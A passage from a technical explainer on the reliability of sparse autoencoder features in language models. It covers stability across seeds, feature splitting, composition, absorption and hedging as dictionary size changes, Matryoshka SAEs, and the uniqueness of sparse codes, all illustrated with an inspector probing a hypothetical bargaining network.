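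$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos\left(a_i, b_j^{(s)}\right) \ge 0.7\right]$$

where $b_j^{(s)}$ is direction $j$ in dictionary $s$. The bracket counts 1 if the dictionary contains at least one direction close enough to $a_i$, and 0 otherwise. Unlike the rule of Paulo and Belrose, this one ignores the encoder and lets several latents share a partner. The second difference hardly matters, since one-to-one matching gave nearly the same set of matched features.

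The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its probability is at least 0.95, meaning it reappears in at least 91 of the 95 comparisons, and unstable if its probability is at most 0.05, meaning it reappears in at most four. They found that 52 percent of features were stable and 10 percent were unstable. The remaining 38 percent fell in between, although Gerasimov and colleagues describe these features as relatively few.

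The inspector wouldn't need 96 SAEs for the features that almost always or almost never reappear. Suppose she trains three more and counts a latent as reproduced if at least two of them contain it. A latent with a reappearance probability of 0.95 passes 99.3 percent of the time, and one with a probability of 0.05 passes 0.7 percent of the time. A latent in the middle group could pass or fail, and she couldn't tell from three runs that it belongs to that group.

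Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the measurement with other types of SAE on the same layer, all with 16,384 latents. HierarchicalTopK is a variant that trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$.

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3 percent | 81.0 percent |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6 percent | 76.4 percent |
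| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3 percent | 61.9 percent |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8 percent | 52.2 percent |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8 percent | 49.9 percent |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7 percent | 52.3 percent |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8 percent | 71.6 percent |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4 percent | 62.0 percent |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8 percent | 60.2 percent |

Within each SAE type, better reconstruction mostly went with a smaller share of stable features. Across types, a ReLU SAE with 91 active latents and a TopK SAE with 32 reconstruct the activations about equally well, but the ReLU SAE has far fewer unstable features. However, it uses almost three times as many latents per token, which gives a person more to read. JumpReLU seems to offer the better tradeoff when reconstruction quality is high. With an explained variance of 0.902, it had 3.8 percent unstable features,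 compared with 11.8 percent for TopK, and needed only 13 more active latents.

Longer training reduced the instability but didn't remove it. As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text for the TopK SAE from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 percent. The stable share was still rising at the end, but more and more slowly. So the inspector can't count on longer training to make an unstable latent stable.

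The unstable share also varies by network and layer. With 16,384 latents, it was 21.9 percent at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 3.1 percent at layer 10. In Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, it was 1.3 percent at layer 12 and 0.5 percent at layer 18. A larger dictionary can lower the unstable share or raise it. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents cut it from 21.9 to 8.8 percent at layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6.2 to 46.8 percent at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. An inspector therefore has to measure stability for the network, layer and dictionary size she plans to use.

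### Whether the unstable features matter

Unstable features may have little effect. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by masking features, which means setting their latents to zero before the decoder reconstructs the activation. Unstable latents were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44 percent, so they masked four unstable features for each stable one to make the comparison fair. They drew the features at random and repeated each draw ten times. Then they measured how much explained variance the SAE lost, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when the masked reconstruction replaced the real activation.

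Masking unstable features changed the explained variance only slightly, and masking even a large number of them had a modest effect on GPT-2's predictions. Masking far fewer stable features did much more damage to both. This is good evidence that most of what the SAE contributes to reconstructing activations and predicting ordinary text comes from features that other seeds also find.

A small change in average loss is weaker evidence about any particular decision, because an average over ordinary text hides rare cases. Suppose a latent is active on one token in 100,000, and removing it raises the prediction loss there by 5, which cuts the probability of the correct token by a factor of almost 150. The average loss over all tokens rises by only 0.00005, too little to notice. A latent for low offers that come with a threat could likewise have almost no effect on general text but determine the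 network's decision when it is bargaining.

Random draws can also miss a small group of very influential features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports on five language models whose activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In these models, SAEs from different seeds shared 47 to 63 percent of their features overall, but only 5 to 11 percent of the 50 most important ones. One would expect the opposite, since the network and its data should determine the important directions best. The cause seems to be the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. Removing it from the SAEs' input raised the shared portion of the top 50 to between 73 and 99.5 percent. The most important features were shared less often than features overall in TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, but not in ReLU SAEs.

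Both results can be true. Fifty features are 0.3 percent of a dictionary of 16,384, so a random sample would contain few of them. But the inspector wants the feature that most influences a decision, and in some networks the most influential features may be the least reproducible, at least until she removes the dominant direction.

### Good explanations from random networks

A clear description doesn't show that the trained network uses a feature either. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made versions of each model with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. They then trained TopK SAEs on the original and random versions and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model described each latent and then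 used the description to predict which tokens activate it.

For the largest model, the descriptions of latents from the random versions predicted about as well as those from the trained one. The gap was wider for small models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separated a trained one-layer network from a random one. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which every occurrence of a token got a fresh random vector, so the activations carried no consistent information about the text, and the scores fell to about chance. The test can therefore produce low scores, but randomizing the network is not enough to cause them.

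One reason may be that the text is already sparse before the network does anything to it. Any one passage contains only a few of the words and topics that exist. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, then a layer that multiplies it by a random matrix $W$ produces

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

This is still a sparse sum with the same code $z$ but different directions. An SAE can recover something real from it, but that is a property of the text, not something the network learned to compute. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small simulations that random networks may make their inputs sparser, and they left open which effect matters more.

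They did find a difference in what the latents respond to. In a trained network, latents in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In the random networks, they still mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score for the descriptions doesn't show that SAEs find something extra in trained networks, though they don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra.

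Retraining separates the two cases much better. The SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on a random-weight GPT-2 had very few stable features over a wide range of cosine thresholds, possibly because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and the SAE only 16,384 latents. If the random network represents little beyond the tokens themselves, each SAE can cover only some of them, and the seed may determine which. Every latent would then be easy to describe, but many would be missing from an SAE trained with another seed.

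The wording of a feature's description is a better guide to its stability than the description's score. In the trained GPT-2, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3 percent of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1 percent and 32.0 percent. After seeing 100 labelled examples, GPT-5 could tell from the description alone whether a feature was stable in 88 of 100 cases. An inspector whose low-offer latent is described as "words starting with 'off'" should suspect that it is unstable, even if that description predicts its activity perfectly.

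### Why the published figures differ

These studies seem to disagree about how much the seed matters. Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each figure counts.

| Source | Result | What it counts | Network and TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | 42 percent | latents with a counterpart in one other run, by encoder and decoder | Pythia-160M, MLP output, 32,768 latents |
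| Paulo and Belrose | 30 percent | the same | Llama 3 8B, MLP output, 131,072 latents |
| Paulo and Belrose | 35 percent | latents with no counterpart in any of eight other runs | Pythia-160M, MLP output, 32,768 latents |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 75 percent | latents with a counterpart in one other run, on average, by decoder only | GPT-2, residual stream, 16,384 latents |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 52 percent | latents with a counterpart in at least 91 of 95 other runs | GPT-2, residual stream, 16,384 latents |
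| Song and colleagues | 0.82 and 0.79 | average cosine of matched decoder directions (PW-MCC) | Pythia-160M, 16,384 latents; Gemma-2-2B, 65,536 latents |

The 42 percent reported by Paulo and Belrose is best compared with the 75 percent reported by Gerasimov and colleagues, because averaging the reappearance probabilities gives the expected overlap with one other run. Some of the 33-point gap must come from the stricter rule, since a latent can match on its decoder direction but not on its encoder. The larger dictionary probably accounts for some of it too. Where in the network the dictionaries were trained is a less likely explanation. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for the MLP output than for the residual stream, so choosing the residual stream should have lowered the figure of Gerasimov and colleagues. Because the two studies differ in all these respects at once, their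 figures don't show how much each difference contributes.

The scores of Song and colleagues look so much better only partly because they are average cosines rather than shares of latents, as explained earlier. In the Pythia SAEs of Paulo and Belrose, the average similarity was 0.72 for latents whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed and 0.33 for the rest, so the average for the whole dictionary can't exceed 0.72. Song and colleagues reached 0.82 on the same network. The comparison is rough, because the 0.72 combines encoder and decoder cosines and PW-MCC uses only the decoder. Song and colleagues also used a dictionary half the size, and their best-case score came from an SAE with only 20 active latents. A smaller dictionary and a smaller $k$ should both raise the overlap, according to the findings of Paulo and Belrose.

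The threshold can change the measured overlap even for a single pair of dictionaries. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on a small amount of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. One of their networks was Qwen3-8B, which is about the size of the Llama model in the table. Its BatchTopK SAE trained on 50 million tokens shared 73 percent of its latents with the reference at a cosine threshold of 0.3, 49 percent at 0.5 and 18 percent at 0.7. The threshold would have mattered much less if the cosines had fallen into two well-separated groups, as in the first Pythia experiment.

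These figures measure the effect of the amount of data, not of the seed. The two SAEs may even have started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues show three matched pairs of features from Gemma-2-2B, and in two of them the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had been initialised independently. If they did start from the same weights, different seeds would probably have lowered the overlap further.

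*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also reports that often less than 50 percent of features survive a change of seed. Like Song and colleagues, it recommends that researchers report stability. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) finds that a single direction from another seed's dictionary adequately fits only 20 percent of decoder columns, though combinations of several directions do better.

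It is harder to explain why studies disagree about TopK and ReLU SAEs. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs the most consistent type and ReLU SAEs among the least. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more consistent than TopK, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Dead latents lowered the ReLU scores in Song and colleagues' study, at least on Pythia-160M. The choice of measure may matter too. On Qwen3-8B, with 50 million tokens of training, Ghosh and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs shared more latents with the reference than BatchTopK SAEs did at a threshold of 0.7 (30 percent against 18), but fewer at a threshold of 0.3 (62 percent against 73). The ReLU dictionaries therefore had more close copies, but also more latents without even a loose match. An average over the whole dictionary could favour BatchTopK, while a count of close copies favours ReLU. The count is the better guide for the inspector,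 because she needs her one latent to have a close copy.

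## What changes with the size of the dictionary

The inspector also has to decide how many latents her SAE should have, and she can't determine the right number from the bargaining network. The choice can matter more than the seed. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs of eight sizes on GPT-2. When two dictionaries were the same size, 94 percent of the latents in one had a neighbour in the other with a cosine similarity above 0.7. But only 57 percent of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary had such a neighbour in the smallest, which had 768 latents.

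Larger dictionaries also overlap less between seeds, but the main effects of size result from what the training loss rewards and would appear even if every seed gave the same dictionary.

### Splitting

The simplest of these changes is feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues noticed and named in 2023. One of their smaller dictionaries had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data that looks like random letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three: one for the letters in base64 text, one for the digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary ASCII characters. Splitting looked fairly harmless at the time, and they conjectured that a large enough dictionary might contain the network's true features.

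Some splits are harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens that begin with a capital L and another for tokens that begin with a lowercase l. Anyone looking for "starts with L" can easily find both. To detect such splits automatically, they used a k-sparse probe, which is a classifier restricted to $k$ latents. They count an additional latent as part of a split if including it raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. The second latent added about 0.08 for the letter L and almost nothing for N.

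In the large dictionary, the low-offer latent might split into three, one each for low offers from companies, private individuals and other programs. Each would look clean and have a good description. If an inspector trained only that dictionary and stopped at the first good latent, the finding would cover only about a third of the cases.

### Stitching dictionaries together

A larger dictionary can also contain something the smaller one missed altogether. Leask and colleagues developed a method called SAE stitching to tell the two cases apart. It turns a small SAE into a larger one step by step.

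1. For each latent in the larger dictionary, find its highest decoder cosine with any latent in the smaller one. If this is below 0.7, call it a novel latent. Otherwise, call it a reconstruction latent.
2. Add the novel latents to the smaller SAE one at a time.
3. Link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the smaller dictionary with which it has a cosine above 0.7. Latents with a direct or indirect link form a group.
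4. In each group, take out the smaller dictionary's latents and put in the larger dictionary's.

The 0.7 threshold came from experiments that added single latents to the 768-latent SAE. A latent with a cosine below 0.7 usually reduced the reconstruction error, so it supplied missing information. A latent above 0.7 usually increased the error, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. On two Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the boundary was 0.4, so a cosine of 0.7 doesn't mean the same thing in every network.

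Leask and colleagues ran the full procedure from 768 latents to 1,536, then to 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288. At each stage, adding the novel latents reduced the error but made more latents active per token. The swaps then lowered that number, because the larger dictionary represents similar information more sparsely.

One of the novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE's 768-latent dictionary had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. When this latent was active, the larger SAE's reconstruction error was 0.29 higher than elsewhere, while the error of the smaller SAE, which had no entry for the phrase, was 0.59 higher.

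Leask and colleagues call units canonical if they are unique, complete and atomic. The novel latents show that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. Their largest dictionary, with 98,304 latents, is probably incomplete too, since the last doubling in size still reduced the error from 1.21 to 1.14. So if the inspector finds no low-offer latent in her dictionary, she can't conclude that the network has no low-offer feature.

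### Composition

Some reconstruction latents had a high cosine similarity with several latents in the smaller dictionary. This is the reverse of splitting, because broad latents have merged into one specific latent.

Leask and colleagues explain this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A blue square then activates two of them. A larger dictionary might have nine latents, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one.

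The sparsity penalty is lower for the nine-latent dictionary than for the six-latent one. Suppose the directions $c$ for blue and $s$ for square are perpendicular and have length 1, and the activation is $x = c + s$. The six-latent dictionary reconstructs $x$ exactly with two latent values of 1, so its penalty is proportional to their sum, 2. The nine-latent dictionary has a column in the direction $(c+s)/\sqrt{2}$ and reconstructs $x$ exactly with a single value of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so its penalty is 29 percent lower. A TopK SAE has no penalty, but the nine-latent dictionary still does better when $k = 1$. It reconstructs $x$ exactly, while the six-latent dictionary can represent only the colour or the shape and so loses half of the squared length of $x$.

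Only large dictionaries have room for composition, which uses a separate latent for each combination of features. Three colours and three shapes need nine latents instead of six, but 30 offer levels and 40 types of partner would need 1,200 instead of 70. Composition should therefore become more common as dictionaries grow.

The example also shows a weakness of the 0.7 threshold. The blue-square direction has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.707, with both blue and square, so it barely counts as a reconstruction latent. A latent for large blue squares, made of three equal parts, would have a cosine of only 0.577 with each. Stitching would classify it as novel even though it only combines existing latents.

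To look for composition directly, Leask and colleagues trained meta-SAEs, which are SAEs trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They trained one with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, with about four meta-latents active for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E, among others. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

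The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions. Leask and colleagues also tested whether the breakdowns made sense to a reader. For each of 1,000 latents, they gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of its active meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's own description from a list of five, where the other four belonged to random latents. It chose correctly for 73 percent of the latents, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

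This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries share parts, and that the parts look like the latents of smaller dictionaries. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the nearest ones from an ordinary SAE of similar size, its reconstruction got only slightly worse. The results are weaker evidence that latents in large dictionaries are only combinations of these parts, because the meta-SAE left 45 percent of the variance unexplained and the multiple-choice test was fairly easy. "German", "scientist" and "famous" are enough to pick out the Einstein latent from four random ones, but they wouldn't distinguish Einstein from Max Planck.

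In the bargaining network, composition could merge the low price with another condition, such as a threat. The inspector would then find one latent for low offers with a threat and another for low offers without one, even if the network's decision depends only on the price. But if the network does treat these two kinds of offer differently, the merged latent is the right one and the plain low-offer latent in the smaller dictionary is too coarse. She can't tell from the dictionary alone which is true.

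### Absorption

Absorption produces a latent that looks general but has exceptions, whereas the latents produced by splitting and composition do what they appear to do. Chanin and colleagues studied absorption with a spelling task, because a word's first letter is easy to check. They gave Gemma-2-2B a prompt with a few words and their first letters, asked for the first letter of another word, and examined the activation at that word. For comparison, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the whole activation, for each letter.

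One Gemma Scope SAE, with about 16,000 latents, had a latent for "starts with S". It was active on most words that begin with S and had an F1 score of 0.81 as a classifier. It did not activate on "short", although the network can spell "short" and the probe classified it correctly. A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead.

The "short" latent carried the spelling information in place of the main latent. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But on this word it activated about five times as strongly as the main latent usually does, so it added about as much of that direction to the network's activations. Ablating it hurt the network's spelling of "short" far more than ablating any other latent did. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part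 from the latent's direction before ablating it.

The cause is the pressure for sparsity, as with the blue square. Let $f_1$ be the general feature and $f_2$ the specific one, which occurs only together with $f_1$. Both directions have length 1 and are perpendicular. Chanin and colleagues consider two latents with these encoder rows and decoder columns:

$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \quad e_2 = f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

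With $\delta = 0$, each latent stands for one feature. With $\delta = 1$, absorption is complete. If the input is $f_1$ alone, the latent values are 1 and 0. If it is $f_1 + f_2$, they are $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. The average sum of the latent values is $p_{10} + (2-\delta)\,p_{11}$, where $p_{10}$ is the probability of $f_1$ alone and $p_{11}$ the probability of both. This falls as $\delta$ rises. In their toy experiment, $p_{10}$ was 0.20 and $p_{11}$ was 0.05, so full absorption lowers the sum from 0.30 to 0.25. (If the SAE must keep its decoder columns at length 1, the second latent's value has to rise to $\sqrt{2}$ and the sum falls only to 0.27.) The SAE they trained on this data did absorb the feature. When they made all the features independent, the SAE recovered every one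 of them.

The specific feature doesn't have to imply the general one every time. When the specific feature occurred without the general one in 5 percent of cases, the general latent still activated on inputs containing both, but at 0.67 instead of 1.00.

The earlier comparisons between dictionaries may all miss absorption. Suppose a small dictionary has a latent that fires whenever $f_1$ occurs, and a large dictionary has one that does the same except when $f_2$ also occurs. In the toy case, their decoder directions have a cosine of 1, and their encoder rows, $f_1$ and $f_1 - f_2$, have a cosine of 0.71. Their firing similarity is 0.89, because the second latent keeps 80 percent of the first's squared activation. With a threshold of 0.7, all three measures would count the two latents as the same feature, even though the second misses a fifth of the cases. Training with another seed may not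 help either, since absorption lowers the loss in every run.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, and no choice of size or sparsity removed it, though a badly chosen sparsity level can cause other problems. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) saw absorption appear as they increased the dictionary size. On a small model trained on children's stories, a 300-latent SAE had a latent for words such as "she", "girl", "Sue" and "Lily". In the 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent.

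Absorption is probably the most dangerous of these failures for the inspector. A proposer might write "you get a single coin", which is always a low offer out of 100. If that phrase has its own latent, the low-offer latent can fail to activate on it. The inspector would then predict that the network accepts, although the other latent carries the low-offer information. She could also ablate the low-offer latent, see the network still reject the single coin, and wrongly conclude that the network decides by some other rule.

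### Hedging

A smaller dictionary has less room for absorption, but it has the opposite problem, hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed that when a dictionary has a latent for only one of two correlated features, it mixes some of the missing feature into that latent.

They began with an SAE that had a single latent. The general feature $f_1$ occurred in 25 percent of cases, and a specific feature $f_2$ occurred in a fifth of those and nowhere else. Ideally the latent would point along $f_1$ and ignore $f_2$. If it tilts towards $f_2$ by an angle $\theta$ instead, and the SAE has no baseline and uses the same direction to read and write, the average squared error from these inputs is

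$$0.20\,\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The first term is the error when $f_1$ occurs alone, and the second is the error when both occur. The total error is 0.050 at $\theta = 0$ and reaches its minimum of 0.038 at about 13 degrees, where the latent's component along $f_2$ is about a quarter of its component along $f_1$. The SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained had roughly this ratio. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't correct the tilt, because $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$, so the tilt doesn't make the latent active more often.

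Hedging can occur even when neither feature implies the other. When the two features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative component of $f_2$. When they were positively correlated, it included a positive component, although a strong enough penalty could prevent this. In both cases, an SAE with two latents recovered both features.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the loss responsible | sparsity | reconstruction |
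| Which features have a latent | both | only one |
| Relation between the features | one implies the other, at least usually | any correlation |
| Effect on the encoder and decoder | different | about the same |
| Gets worse as the dictionary | grows | shrinks |

To measure hedging on Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones. They subtracted the movement along random directions and compared the result with that from a copy of the SAE trained for just as long without new latents. Hedging was much stronger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as the dictionaries grew but hadn't reached zero at 65,536.

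A separate test added one latent to an SAE with 8,192. The new latent learned to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. Among the old latents, the one for "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use, lost the largest component along the new latent's direction. So its original direction had been partly about style sheets, which someone reading its description wouldn't have guessed.

Low offers to the bargaining network may often be rude. If the dictionary has no latent for rudeness, its low-offer latent will partly encode rudeness, and it may respond too strongly to a rude fair offer and too weakly to a polite low one. Ablating this latent would remove some of the tone along with the price. If the network then changed its decision, an inspector couldn't be sure that the price was responsible.

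Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe the dilemma more generally. A dictionary with fewer latents than the layer has concepts must omit some concepts or mix several in one latent, while one with more must have unused or duplicate latents. A real dictionary can have both kinds of problem at once, with absorption among the features it has latents for and hedging caused by those it lacks. Zhang and Wang also find that the latents with the largest share of the total activation tend to be less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. An inspector looking for the main cause of a decision may well be examining one of these latents.

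### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues tried to get around the choice of size by training several sizes at once. Their Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, has a single list of latents, and the loss requires the first few to reconstruct the activation without the rest:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

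Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes, and the last term discourages dead latents. Suppose the sizes were 300 and 1,000, and one of the first 300 latents represented female words. That latent could no longer fail to fire on "Lily" without increasing the smaller SAE's error, even if latent 801 represented "Lily", because the smaller SAE does not include latent 801.

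On artificial data in which specific features occur only together with general ones, the Matryoshka SAE kept its general latents active and recovered directions close to the true ones, while an ordinary SAE absorbed the general features. On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues report much less absorption and less composition than in ordinary SAEs, but slightly worse reconstruction. In *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs likewise did far better than other types at keeping concepts apart and slightly worse at reconstruction.

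But some of these tests are unreliable. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether ablating the latents for one category damages a classifier for that category without damaging classifiers for the others. Spurious correlation removal checks whether ablating a few latents removes the bias from a deliberately biased classifier. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that both scores could fall as an SAE trained, so an untrained SAE could score higher than a trained one. He recommends using neither test. He also compared four variants of the Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures separated the variants better than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. He didn't audit the absorption test, which matters most here.

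The better support comes from data with known features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) has 16,384 artificial features, many of them in hierarchies, and recommends SAEs with 4,096 latents because real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than there are features. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, despite their poor explained variance. They did less well when few latents were active, apparently because many of their latents were dead. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data best but matched the true features poorly, so choosing between the two by reconstruction error would have favored the SAEs that matched the true features less well.

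The design also makes hedging worse, since its inner levels are in effect very small SAEs. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues point out that hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder row, while absorption subtracts some. They tried to make the two errors cancel by giving the inner levels less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave an almost perfect dictionary. When the specific features occurred in 2, 20 and 50 percent of the general feature's cases, no single weight worked for all three. The best compromise still absorbed a little of the rarest and hedged a little on the most common. A real network has thousands of such relations, so the cancellation can only be approximate.

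Matryoshka SAEs may also learn less consistent features across training runs. In the comparison by Song and colleagues, they were less consistent than ordinary BatchTopK SAEs on both language models. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nested loss doesn't guarantee the same features across runs or sparsity levels. So the inspector might get a low-offer latent with fewer holes but have more trouble finding it again with another seed. Nobody seems to have measured absorption and seed agreement on the same set of SAEs, so it's unclear which design is better overall.

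### Looking for the low-offer latent at several sizes

Since no single size is safe, the inspector should train dictionaries of several sizes, say 2,048, 8,192, 32,768 and 131,072 latents, on the same layer and the same text. In each one she can use a k-sparse probe to find the latents that best identify low offers. She has an advantage over most researchers, because she can write as many offers as she likes and knows which ones are below 40 percent.

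She can use the sweep to detect splitting and hedging. If one latent is enough at 2,048 but the probe needs three at 32,768, the latent has probably split, and she can look at how the parts differ. If the low-offer direction loses some rudeness once a larger dictionary has a latent for rude messages, the smaller dictionary was hedging. The sweep probably won't reveal a best size. When Leask and colleagues used single latents to classify text in eight datasets, the effect of dictionary size varied by dataset.

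Next she should group related latents across dictionary sizes, as in stitching, and treat each group as one candidate. This puts the parts of a split latent back together and reveals composition, where a latent in a large dictionary is linked to both the low-offer latent and the threat latent in a smaller one. She has to choose the cosine threshold for her own network, since 0.7 suited GPT-2 and 0.4 suited Gemma.

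Grouping by direction won't find absorption. The "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, far below any sensible threshold. To find absorption, she has to look for low offers on which no latent in her group is active. She can use the procedure of Chanin and colleagues almost unchanged. Suppose she writes 1,000 low offers in many different wordings, and a linear probe on the activations recognises 960 of them. At least one latent in her group is active on 900 of these. For each of the other 60, she ablates the active latents one at a time and measures how much each affects the network's decision. If one has a clearly larger effect than the rest and its direction has some component along the probe's, it has absorbed the low-offer feature in that case.

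If this happens in 45 of the 60 cases, the absorption rate is 45 out of 960, or 4.7 percent. She still has to explain the other 15. Chanin and colleagues think their measure underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where several latents absorb the feature together and cases where the main latent is weak but not silent. The measure also stops working in later layers. By about layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the network has moved the spelling information to the position where it answers, so ablating anything at the original word after that has little effect. For those layers, they suggest measuring how much of the probe's direction each latent writes.

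For a condition that she can already name and label, the probe is a better detector than the SAE. In the spelling experiments, no latent classified first letters as well as the probe did. The SAE is useful for conditions she hasn't thought of, such as the deadline or the threat that overrides the price, and for conditions where she lacks the labels to search for silent cases.

Each latent she finds this way joins the group, so she may end up with ten latents instead of the one she had hoped for. All of them then have to reappear in dictionaries trained with other seeds. If each has a 95 percent chance of appearing in another dictionary, independently of the others, all ten will appear only about 60 percent of the time.

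## Why one network admits several dictionaries

Some of the inspector's ten latents may not reappear in the second dictionary. This could happen for three reasons, and what she should do depends on which one it is.

- Training may have stopped at different local optima. A local optimum is a dictionary that no small change improves, although a better one may exist elsewhere. Better training would then bring the two dictionaries closer together.
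- The mathematical problem may have several solutions. Two dictionaries, or two codes from the same dictionary, can fit the activations equally well, and more training won't choose between them. An extra requirement, such as the lowest sum of latent values, might.
- The network itself may have no preferred set of directions. If it represents the day of the week as a position in a plane, the plane has no natural axes. A rule could make every SAE choose the same axes, but they would come from the rule and not from the network.

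These causes can overlap, and there is some evidence for each.

### When an activation has only one sparse code

Start with an easier problem, in which the inspector already has the dictionary and only needs the code. Take three directions in the plane:

$$a_1 = (1,0), \qquad a_2 = (0,1), \qquad a_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,1)$$

The activation $(1,1)$ equals both $a_1 + a_2$ and $\sqrt{2}\,a_3$, so a TopK SAE with $k = 2$ can reconstruct it exactly with either code. A ReLU SAE would favour the single latent because that code's values have a lower sum, as with the blue square earlier. Other activations also have more than one code. For example, $(3,1)$ equals both $3a_1 + a_2$ and $2a_1 + \sqrt{2}\,a_3$.

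The classical uniqueness conditions rule such cases out. One of them uses the spark of a dictionary $D$, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. (Directions are linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them is zero without all the weights being zero.) Every activation has at most one code with $k$ active latents if

$$\text{spark}(D) > 2k$$

If two different codes $z$ and $z'$ gave the same activation, then $D(z - z') = 0$. Each code has at most $k$ nonzero entries, so their difference has at most $2k$. The dictionary would therefore contain a linearly dependent set of at most $2k$ directions.

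In the plane example, no two directions are parallel, but $a_1 + a_2 - \sqrt{2}\,a_3 = 0$, so the spark is 3. This is enough for $k = 1$, which requires a spark greater than 2. But $k = 2$ requires a spark greater than 4, which is impossible for three or more directions in a plane because any three vectors there are linearly dependent.

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) describes a lower bound on the spark as the classical way to make codes unique. In 768 dimensions the spark can be as high as 769, far more than uniqueness requires at $k = 40$. But checking the bound for 4,096 latents would mean testing every set of 80 directions, and there are about $10^{170}$ of them.

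Mutual coherence is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary:

$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |\langle d_i, d_j \rangle|$$

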